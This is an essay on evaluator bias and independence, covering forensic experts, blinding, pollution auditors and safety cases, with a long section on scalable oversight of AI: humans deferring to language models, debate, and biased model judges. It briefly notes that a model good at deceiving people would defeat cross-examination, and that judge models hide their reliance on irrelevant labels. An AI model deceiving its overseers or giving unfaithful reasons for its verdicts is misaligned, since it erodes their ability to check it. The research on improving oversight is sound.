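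Each evaluator's error has a part shared with the other evaluators and a private part. Testers who have all read the developer's optimistic summary may share an error, while a tester who misreads a log file makes a private one. The correlation between evaluators' errors is the shared variance divided by the total variance. The table starts with five testers whose error variance is half shared and half private, then compares a remedy that halves the private variance with one that halves the shared variance. Typical error is the square root of the variance, in percentage points.

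| | Typical error of one tester | Correlation | Typical error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20.0 | 0.50 | 15.5 |
| Private variance halved | 17.3 | 0.67 | 14.8 |
| Shared variance halved | 17.3 | 0.33 | 11.8 |

Both remedies help each evaluator by the same amount, so an experiment on individual evaluators would show no difference between the remedies. The panel gains much more from the second remedy because it reduces the errors evaluators share. Averaging already removes most of the errors particular to each evaluator, but none of the shared ones.

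Most experiments on considering the opposite and accountability measured individuals, so they can't show whether either remedy makes evaluators more independent. In the forecasting tournament run by Chang and colleagues, people judged on their method did worse than people judged on accuracy. The gap was about three times as large when the researchers scored each group's average forecast as when they scored individual forecasters. This could mean that people who followed the same guidelines made more similar mistakes, but the researchers did not report how correlated the mistakes were, and other differences between the two analyses could also explain the larger gap.

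### How each remedy could change the correlation

Accountability can raise the correlation between evaluators' errors. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards it, as Tetlock and colleagues found with political opinions. If five testers answer to a manager who strongly wants one product to pass and doesn't mind about another, all five will tend to rate the first too generously. If this raises r from 0.1 to 0.5, the panel is equivalent to fewer than half as many independent testers as before, even if every tester has thought harder.

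Hiding the manager's opinion removes the most obvious cause of shared errors, but testers can still guess what it is, and colleagues in the same company will probably guess alike. Accountable testers who work from the same file may also share errors because they read the same irrelevant facts. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, accountable students let irrelevant facts weaken their predictions more than other students did.

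Considering the opposite has a different limitation, because an evaluator who argues against a view still starts from it. A tester who thinks a hospital's scheduling system is safe because it has never crashed might argue against that view by saying it could crash on a busy day. Four colleagues with the same opinion will probably think of that objection first too. All five become a little less confident, and none asks whether the system ever books a patient into the wrong clinic.

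On the other hand, if the shared error is a misleading first impression, arguing against it might remove the part of the error that averaging can't remove. Which of these happens probably depends on whether the testers think of different objections. An organisation could encourage them to do so by giving each tester a different plausible way the system might fail and asking them to explain how it could happen, much as Hirt and Markman did.

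### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered a case about compensation and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been prepared by the experimenters. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. For some participants, the third person also agreed. For others, the third person argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave identical arguments,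 so only the participant's belief about the speaker could make a difference between them.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the case materials or other people's comments. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, say that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view, while real dissent did more to start them thinking in new directions.

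One possible reason is that people didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth and colleagues therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned position and another disagreed, but not what the third believed. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, and the real dissenter led to better results than all three advocates.

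One devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, and the others knew it, but being assigned the role was apparently enough to weaken the effect. A manager who asks a known sceptic to "play devil's advocate" may therefore make the sceptic less useful.

In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong. A dissenter can therefore be useful on a panel without being more accurate than the other members.

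These experiments measured thoughts and solutions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied the search for evidence, which is closer to confirmation bias, using 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They first found out which option each person favoured, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

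Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Confidence seems to explain part of the difference. People have reason to feel sure when everyone agrees with them, and a colleague who is only playing a part gives them little reason to doubt their view.

These results compare devil's advocates with real dissenters, so they do not show that devil's advocates are useless. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, compared having a devil's advocate with having none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, similarly report that past research found devil's advocates better than expert advice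 without any conflict.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since 1969, many of which compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates a plan and a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with working managers, favoured dialectical inquiry. But case studies usually lack a randomly chosen comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of what caused a good decision.

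The two sets of findings are consistent if a devil's advocate is better than no dissent and a real dissenter is better still. The formula suggests another reason to prefer a real dissenter. A panel of five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.5 is worth 1.7 independent evaluators. If one of them plays devil's advocate and then gives the same estimate as before, the correlation can change only through the arguments' effect on the others' estimates. Replacing that person with an equally accurate evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises the panel's worth to 2.3.

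A manager can't create an independent evaluator on demand, but can avoid losing one who is already there. When evaluators write down their judgments before a discussion, they reveal disagreements they might otherwise keep to themselves after hearing the majority.

### Why evaluators trust their own willpower

Both remedies rely on evaluators to notice and correct their own bias, and evaluators tend to think they can. Zapf and colleagues surveyed 1,099 mental-health professionals who assess people for courts. Most were concerned about bias in their field, but also believed that evaluators could reduce it by consciously trying to set aside their expectations.

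Smaller surveys are consistent with this. *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, a study of 80 forensic mental-health professionals, found evidence of a bias blind spot. Palo Alto University's *Fairness among clinicians* describes another survey, in which most psychologists could tell well-known biases from ones the researchers had made up. But nearly all of them thought introspection was an effective remedy, although research has found that it is not.

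Introspection fails to reveal bias because a biased judgment feels much like a fair one. When psychologists review their own reports, the reasons that led to their conclusions will still seem good.

### Experts and the side that hired them

Courts are a good place to test independence because each side can hire its own expert. But researchers can't tell from real cases whether being hired changes an expert's opinion, since lawyers look for experts they think will support them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem by deceiving the experts he studied. He recruited more than 100 experienced forensic experts, partly by offering free training, and had them assess real offenders' files for what they thought was a legal case.

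*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports on 108 psychologists and psychiatrists who reviewed the same files, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The evaluators scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments, which are meant to limit the role of personal opinion.

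Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert would score an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of defence experts would. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues concluded that only some experts showed the effect.

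Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, this did not change how the experts saw themselves. Their own scores may not have been very convincing evidence, because an expert who learns that they rated an offender as more dangerous than most others did can conclude that they are strict or noticed something the others missed. The bias becomes clear only when someone compares the two groups, which no single expert can do.

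According to *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), the standard legal view is that the bias does little harm if each side has an expert, because the errors cancel out. The paper objects that this view relies on three untested assumptions: that errors on both sides are equally large, that the average of the two opinions is closer to the truth, and that judges and jurors settle on something like that average. If one expert puts a risk 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, the average is right. If the second expert is only 2 points too low, the average is 4 points too high.

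The errors may well be unequal. Wong and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Sheppard and Vidmar in which students witnessed a fight and then spoke to a lawyer. Witnesses for the defence distorted the facts in the defendant's favour, while witnesses for the prosecution showed less bias. Jurors may also side with whichever expert seems more confident or likeable. In many other settings, such as a company audit, there is no opposing expert.

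### Keeping information from evaluators

Blinding means keeping potentially biasing information from an evaluator. For example, an expert who doesn't know which side is paying can't favour that side because it pays. Blinding works even for evaluators who think they don't need it.

Outside information can reverse fingerprint examiners' judgments. Wong and colleagues describe studies in which British researchers gave experts pairs of prints that they had earlier judged to match, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. This time, someone suggested that the matches were known to be false. Most of the examiners' judgments changed from a match to no match.

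Wong and colleagues also cite a comparison of radiologists looking for signs of asbestos exposure in X-rays. Those hired by people claiming compensation found signs far more often than blinded radiologists did. But some of that difference may come from lawyers choosing radiologists who were likely to find them, and blinding would not change the opinions of a radiologist who sees asbestos damage in nearly every X-ray.

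Complete blinding is often impractical. A psychiatrist can't assess a defendant without knowing the defendant's history, and a fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because the surface can distort it. A compromise is to control the order in which evaluators receive information. In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner must then document any later change to that first analysis. The FBI's examiners did not work in this order in the Mayfield case.

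Blinding can also keep evaluators from repeating each other's errors. A second examiner who knows that the first found a match is likely to repeat any mistake the first one made, so agreement among several examiners may be worth little more than one opinion. But blinding can't remove every shared error. If two people's prints look very similar, the resemblance may mislead several blinded examiners in the same way.

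### The RAND experiment

Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested whether blinding makes experts more accurate on a problem with a known answer. They recruited participants through nine scientific societies. Of the 580 people who completed the experiment, more than half had served as expert witnesses. The researchers told some participants that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence, and did not tell the rest who had hired them.

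The case was about a theft of company secrets. About 10% of the people in a building had used a certain stairwell. Face-recognition software correctly identified 99% of the people who had used the stairwell and wrongly identified 11% of those who had not. The software identified the defendant. How likely is it that the defendant used the stairwell?

Of 1,000 people in the building, 100 used the stairwell. The software identifies 99 of them, but it also wrongly identifies 99 of the 900 who did not. A person it identifies therefore has a 50% chance of having used the stairwell, but 88% of the people who had to work this out without help got it wrong.

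Before answering, about half of the participants read that 12 scientists with doctorates had all agreed on 50%. The table shows how far participants' answers were from 50%, on average, in percentage points.

| Who they thought had hired them | Without the panel's answer | With the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Not told | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution | 34.8 | 33.3 |

Blinded experts were no more accurate than those working for the defence, and not reliably more accurate than those working for the prosecution. Wong and colleagues suggest that a short written case may not create much loyalty, because it involves no coaching by lawyers and no large fee.

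A bigger problem is that the measure ignores the direction of an error. When the correct answer is 50%, a prosecution expert who says 90% and a defence expert who says 10% are both 40 points out. Every expert could therefore have leaned towards their own side without any difference appearing in the table. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare the answers themselves and check whether the prosecution's experts gave higher ones. Murrie and colleagues compared scores in this way, so the RAND result does not contradict theirs.

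People who first answered alone and then saw the panel's answer reduced their average error from 33.7 points to 27.7. The remaining error is surprisingly large, since anyone who accepted the panel's answer would have had no error.

Wong and colleagues also repeated the analysis without 98 people who had answered 10% and may have misunderstood the question. People who saw the panel's answer after giving their own still improved, but those who saw it first no longer differed from those who did not. Most of those excluded seem to have come from the group without the panel's answer, where their large errors had raised the average. The improvement after seeing the panel's answer is therefore the more reliable result.

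Giving everyone the same answer makes them more accurate but less independent. If the panel had wrongly agreed on 90%, its answer would have pulled people towards the same mistake. The 12 scientists on the panel reduced this risk among themselves by each writing down an answer and the reasoning behind it before seeing anyone else's, then exchanging their reasoning anonymously. Ten were right at the start, and the other two corrected themselves in the second round, one of them persuaded by the others' arguments.

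The unaided answers also show that different mistakes can offset each other when averaged. The typical person was 34 points out, but the average of all their answers was 43%, only 7 points from the truth. Many people had answered 10%, the share of people who used the stairwell, while many others had answered between 85% and 100%, close to the software's success rate. These errors nearly cancelled out, partly by luck. The median answer was 25%, so an organisation that used it instead of the average would have been badly wrong.

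Even if blinding works, someone has to arrange it. Wong and colleagues describe a 2010 proposal by Robertson in which an independent body, such as a scientific association, would choose an expert at random and handle all communication. The party could use the expert's opinion in court or, if it was unfavorable, keep it private. Parties might accept this arrangement because mock jurors found blinded experts more credible.

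A party that can withhold unfavourable opinions may also be able to keep consulting blinded experts until one favours it. If each expert has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring the party, and the party can consult up to five, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one who does. The court would then hear a sincere, unbiased expert whose opinion was still a poor guide to the truth. Requiring parties to disclose how many experts they consulted would make this harder.

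### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who visits a factory can't be blinded to who owns it. In many regulated markets the company also chooses and pays the auditor, and AI developers that hire outside evaluators have a similar arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants must commission audits of their pollution.

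For two years, the researchers changed who assigned, paid and checked the auditors at some plants and kept the existing system at the rest. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and far less often said that a plant met the standard when it did not. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

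Most experiments on bias measure only the evaluator's judgment, but in this one better judgments also led the plants to change their behaviour. A plant that can count on a favourable report has little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

The old reports also show how completely evaluators can lose their independence. If every auditor would report a plant's emissions as just below the limit, whatever they really were, a second audit would repeat the error of the first, and five audits would be about as informative as one. The auditors' errors also favored the plant they were judging.

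Considering the opposite or appealing to fairness would be unlikely to help much. Auditors who keep reporting figures just under the limit probably know that the figures are wrong, so the problem is their incentives more than their reasoning. The reform changed whom they were accountable to, from a customer who wanted a particular answer to someone who wanted an accurate one.

The experiment shows the effect of the whole package. Because the changes came together, comparing plants under the old and new systems can't show how much each of them contributed. A regulator could still introduce some of them separately:

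| Change made alone | What it removes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | The plant's power to choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | The plant may delay payment or offer more for a good report |
| Someone else pays the auditor | The plant's control over the fee | The plant can still choose an auditor known to be lenient |
| Someone else checks the readings | The auditor's confidence that nobody will notice a false report | The auditor may take the risk if the checks are rare or have no consequences |

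The effect of checking is the easiest to separate, because a regulator can remeasure emissions at a sample of plants without changing how the plants hire auditors. The effects of assignment and payment are harder to separate, because making only one of these changes leaves the plant with some influence over the auditor. To measure the effect of each change, researchers would have to randomly assign plants to all eight combinations of the three.

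In the experiment with forensic experts, Murrie and colleagues decided which side each expert would work for, so neither side could pick a sympathetic one. The experts still leaned towards the side they believed had hired them. Random assignment may stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, but an auditor who sees the company as a client could still give it the benefit of the doubt.

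## Tests with human and machine evaluators of AI output

The auditors in Gujarat could measure a plant's emissions, whatever they chose to report, but people who check an AI system's answers may have far less expertise in the subject than the system. Researchers call attempts to supervise such systems scalable oversight. The evaluators have little to go on except the system's reputation. If it is usually right, they will expect each answer to be right before they look at any evidence.

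### Arguments for both answers

*Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people in this position. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was, and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four.

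Before questioning the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. This is a form of considering the opposite in which the model supplies the reasons, so participants don't have to argue against their own view, which Koriat and colleagues found many people struggle to do properly. But participants may still not take the opposing argument seriously.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
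|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so someone who starts at even odds and moves 1.60 towards the model's answer ends up 83% sure of it, while someone who moves 1.07 ends up 74% sure. People who read both arguments therefore deferred less to the model, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time, and those who had not read the arguments did significantly worse.

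When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. This analysis was unplanned and rests on only 96 answers in each group, but the difference was too large to be easily explained by chance.

The gain could have occurred even if the arguments did not help people recognise the model's mistakes. The researchers found no sign that the arguments reduced deference more when the model was wrong than when it was right. But an equal loss of confidence can correct more wrong answers than it spoils right ones if people were already less sure of the wrong ones. Someone whose confidence falls from 60% to 45% changes their answer, while someone whose confidence falls from 90% to 80% does not. Participants had moved only about half as far towards the model's answer when it was wrong (0.80, compared with 1.51 when it was right).

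Both Brier scores look too high, since someone who was right 69% of the time and always claimed to be certain would score only 0.31. The researchers probably added the squared errors for both answers, as Chang and colleagues did, which doubles the scores.

Recchia and colleagues explain the worse score by noting that people who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The averages don't quite support this. If people started at the overall average of 53%, the two shifts would leave them about 85% and 77% sure of a model that was right 75% of the time. By the break-even rule, the less confident group should have scored slightly better. The worse score must come from how confidence varied between individual answers, which the averages don't show.

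Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. The researchers read these 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not need to catch a mistake. Another 12 involved things like a misplaced click or a participant who learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. That is about one in five of the 192 cases, even though the instructions had recommended cross-examining the model. Looking for contradictions would also fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

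### Why a bonus is not accountability

The same study tested a £6 bonus that only half of the participants knew about. Knowing about it had no detectable effect on their accuracy or on how much they deferred to the model.

Participants earned the bonus only if their conversations helped GPT-3.5 raise its accuracy by at least ten percentage points, regardless of whether their own answers were right. The researchers showed the model each participant's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions. Nobody earned the bonus, though one participant came close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. A small payment tied so indirectly to people's own answers gives them little reason to think differently about a question on contract law.

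Even a large bonus for correct answers would differ from accountability. It gives people a reason to want the right answer, but they don't have to defend that answer to anyone, so they don't need to anticipate objections. In Tetlock's experiments, people became more self-critical because they had to imagine what an audience whose views they didn't know might object to.

All the participants in the study faced the same accountability requirement. They knew from the start that they would have to write down how they had reached each conclusion and what had made them doubt the model. Without a group that was free of this requirement for comparison, their poor results don't show that explaining oneself is useless.

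### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

People in the first study had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

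The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead to anything useful.

More worryingly, the research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who received $15 for each correct answer.

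One of the questions suggests how this can happen. The task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both options began with the same words and differed only in the word for "cry". The model's explanation covered the meaning of the opening words, and two of the six suggested research questions were about words that the options shared. Someone who looks up those words and finds the model's translations correct has learned almost nothing about which option is better (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). But it is easy to count each correct detail in favour of the conclusion, and a long explanation contains many details.

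Honest research can turn up misleading evidence, so a rise in confidence does not prove bias in any single case. On average, though, people who read evidence fairly should become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more. The main alternative explanation is that websites are misleading on the same questions the model got wrong. To test this, the researchers would need to know how often people answered those questions correctly without seeing the model's answer.

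Ten other people did the research without AI and were right 73% of the time. Research combined with the model's answer did no better than either alone, though with only ten people, the true figure for research alone could be several points higher or lower. The ten people's scores also varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten outscored all 106, and two did worse than almost all of them. If everyone had copied the model, they would all have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread among the 106 is what we would expect if many of their errors came from the model.

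*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar problem in decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave written reasons for its advice, people were more likely to accept good advice but less likely to reject bad advice. In most conditions, people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

### Newer tests of debate

The two models that Recchia and colleagues used date from 2023, and current models are right far more often. It is therefore more reasonable to trust them, but their remaining errors are harder to study. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a new procedure doubles the share of its errors that people correct, from 38% to 76%. Overall accuracy would rise by less than two points, so an experiment that measured only overall accuracy could easily miss the improvement.

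As models improve, people may also add less to their accuracy. In a 2022 study by Bowman and others, people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest. This strategy does better than the model alone only if people know things the model doesn't.

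More recent experiments have mostly tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models told to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

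That experiment compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. A judge who always believed that adviser would be right 50% of the time, whereas a judge who always believed GPT-4 in Recchia's second study would be right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore beat that adviser without being better than trusting a good model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that chose which answer to defend.

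It is less clear whether language models can benefit from debate as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result from experiments in which a weak model judged a stronger model's proposed answer after seeing a critic's argument. The weak model's verdicts were meant to serve as a training signal. The two results may be compatible, because a judge has to give up a belief to correct its own judgment, but not to assess someone else's answer for the first time. Ten discoveries are also too few to show how far the first result applies to other topics.

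### Teaching language models to test their own hypotheses

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's number game for language models. The model alternates between guessing the hidden rule and testing a new triple of numbers. They ran 80 games with each model under three sets of instructions. The first was close to Wason's original. In the second, Think-in-Opposites, the model must pick a feature of the example, come up with a triple that is opposite in that respect, and check whether it still fits. In the third, the DAX and MED version, the model must find two rules at once.

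The printed summary says that these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. That figure covers only the six tests in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The other five tests, without this reasoning, went less well. (Three models took part in both ways, so there were eight different models in all.)

| Average success | Original instructions | Think-in-Opposites | DAX and MED |
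|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Averaged over all eleven tests and both remedies, the success rate rose from 32% to 39%. Even within one model, the effect can differ greatly depending on whether the model reasons first. The DAX and MED instructions raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to 60% when it reasoned first, but cut it from 33% to 10% when it did not. Without reasoning, the model had to produce two rules in a couple of lines, which may have made the task harder without giving it room to use the second rule.

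Think-in-Opposites ends with an instruction to test triples that confirm the model's current idea and triples that contradict it. A model that follows this instruction will run more contradicting tests whether or not it learns anything from them, so a lower bias score alone is weak evidence that the model really checked its ideas. Finding more of the hidden rules is better evidence, because the instructions did not reveal them.

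But the scoring was generous, because a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even one it later abandoned, and it could make dozens of guesses in each game. An instruction that made a model revise its guesses more often could therefore raise its score without improving its final answer. The final answer matters most for an evaluator, which has to settle on one verdict. Jhaveri and colleagues also did not test a plain request to think carefully, so they could not show whether the content of the instructions mattered. They acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point that tests expected to fail are most useful when the true rule is broad, as most of the rules in their study were.

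The best evidence that the models weren't merely obeying the Think-in-Opposites instruction comes from models tested without it. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on its own tests from games played under that instruction, then gave it the original instructions. Its success rate in new games rose from 41% to 64%. On a different puzzle, about which objects switch on a machine, it improved from 57% to 77%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B hardly improved (32% to 34%).

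Training helped the smaller model more on competition mathematics. When the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before training. The larger model's gains were too small to be reliable. Most evaluators also face a harder situation than this, because nobody tells them which of their verdicts are wrong.

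### Asking a model how it could be wrong

A simpler approach is to ask a model, after it answers, whether it could be wrong. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried this on ChatGPT-4o with three kinds of question. In one, the model had to assign words to either Sara or John. It gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "salary" and "career". When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes.

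In the second example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an organ that does not exist, and pointed out only afterwards that the disease seemed to be fictional. In the third, it explained why having too many choices makes people less satisfied, without mentioning that the evidence is disputed. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. The model brought up the controversy when asked the follow-up question.

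Hills ran each example more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar results with three other companies' models. The examples show that a model can produce relevant objections that it left out of its first answer. They don't show that it can detect its own errors, because Hills chose questions on which the first answer was already known to be flawed. If a model replies "Yes, I could be wrong" to everyone, that reply provides no evidence about any particular answer. The useful part of the reply is the specific objection, because a person can check it, for example by looking up the review of 50 experiments, but can't verify a general expression of doubt.

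There is good reason to suspect that asking a model how it could be wrong pushes it towards doubt. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that the wording of a question can substantially change how accurately language models answer it. For example, a model can be asked what evidence supports the view that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful, or what evidence challenges it, and each version invites the model to argue one side. Asking how it could be wrong is also a leading question, and may produce an objection to a correct answer as readily as to a mistaken one.

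A simple calculation shows when a model should be allowed to change its verdict in response. Suppose that it gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability p. After the question, it reverses a share w of its wrong verdicts and a share r of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by:

w(1 − p) − rp

This is positive only if w / r, the likelihood ratio of a reversal, is greater than p / (1 − p), the odds that the first verdict was right. A model that is right 80% of the time must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19. If the first model reverses 30% of its verdicts when challenged, whether they were right or wrong, its accuracy falls from 80% to 62%, even though its replies may look open-minded.

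To find out whether a model rechecks its verdict when challenged or simply gives in, researchers need to challenge both right and wrong verdicts and count how often it reverses each. They could also ask some copies of the model why a verdict might be wrong and others why the same verdict might be right. If the final verdict depends mainly on which question they ask, the model is following the question's wording.

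### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, so bias in these judges can affect which answers a new model learns to give. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested how irrelevant labels affect such judges. They favoured an answer labelled as new over one labelled as dating from 1950, and an answer credited to a human over one credited to a language model. On one set of answers, swapping the date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16%, compared with 4% for a Gemini model. The judges did not acknowledge relying on the labels, so a judge asked to explain its verdict may give good reasons that had little to do with it.

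*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) comes closest to the test needed for a prompted check, because it counts good and bad reversals separately. It studied agentic judges, which are models that can investigate a case before giving a verdict. A hint in the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reverse 18% of the verdicts it would otherwise have got right and correct 30% of those it would have got wrong. The table shows the results of two attempts to reduce the hint's influence, both based on observing the judge's behavior.

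| | Right verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, no remedy | 18% | 30% |
| Hint, first remedy | 8% | 13% |
| Hint, second remedy | 16% | 29% |

The first remedy cut reversals of both right and wrong verdicts by more than half. But the judge was 1.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one before the remedy and 1.6 times as likely after it. The remedy made the judge less open to suggestion but no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. On these figures, it would improve accuracy only for a judge that was right more than about 63% of the time without the hint, because a less accurate judge would lose more good reversals than it avoided bad ones.

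*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) makes criticism a separate step. A critic, which can be another model or the judge itself, looks for signs of bias in the judge's first verdict. The judge then sees the verdict and the criticism and decides again. The judge is told that the criticism is only for reference and that the first verdict may still be valid, which puts less pressure on it to change its verdict than simply asking how it could be wrong. But because the judge sees its first verdict, it could simply repeat it. A judge that had not seen that verdict could give a more independent opinion.

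Using several models doesn't guarantee independence either. Kim and Torr warn that when similar models debate each other, a shared mistake can gain support with each round until it looks like a consensus. Their method uses one model and doesn't ask it for objections. They give the model pairs of questions with opposite slants and record the difference in its internal activity. They then add different amounts of this difference while the model answers, which creates versions that lean more or less towards each side, and combine the versions' answers.

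They report that this reduced the influence of slanted questions and matched or outperformed debate between copies of a single model, with much less computing. The model was not told to doubt anything, so compliance with such an instruction cannot explain the result. But all the versions come from the same model, so if it learned a false fact in training, they may all repeat it however the question is worded.

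## What follows for red teams and safety assessments

Before an air force flies an aircraft or a company releases an AI model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. A safety assessment is that decision and the testing and reading behind it. Assessors often work from a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people who build or run the system usually write the safety case, and they may also set up a red team, a group that looks for faults by attacking the system or arguing against it.

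Safety assessors who start from the conclusion that a system is safe and then collect support for it are doing what a defence lawyer does. This is harmless if somebody else judges the result, but dangerous if the same people rely on it to decide whether to go ahead. Red team members start by assuming that there are faults, so they are less likely to make this mistake, but they may try only the attacks they expect to work. If they get credit only for finding faults, they also have a reason to report odd but harmless behaviour as a fault.

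### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the British government's inquiry, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. His report of that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), states that the aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

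Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he writes that the safety case became a tick-box exercise and that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

A clean 30-year record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a design fault would destroy one aircraft somewhere in the fleet every 30 years on average. The chance that it destroys none in a given 30 years is e⁻¹, or 37%, so a clean record is only 2.7 times as likely without the fault as with it. Someone who initially gave the fault a 50% chance of existing should still give it 27% after seeing the record. The engineers also seem to have used the record twice, first as a reason to believe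 the aircraft was safe and then as a reason not to look hard for evidence that it wasn't.

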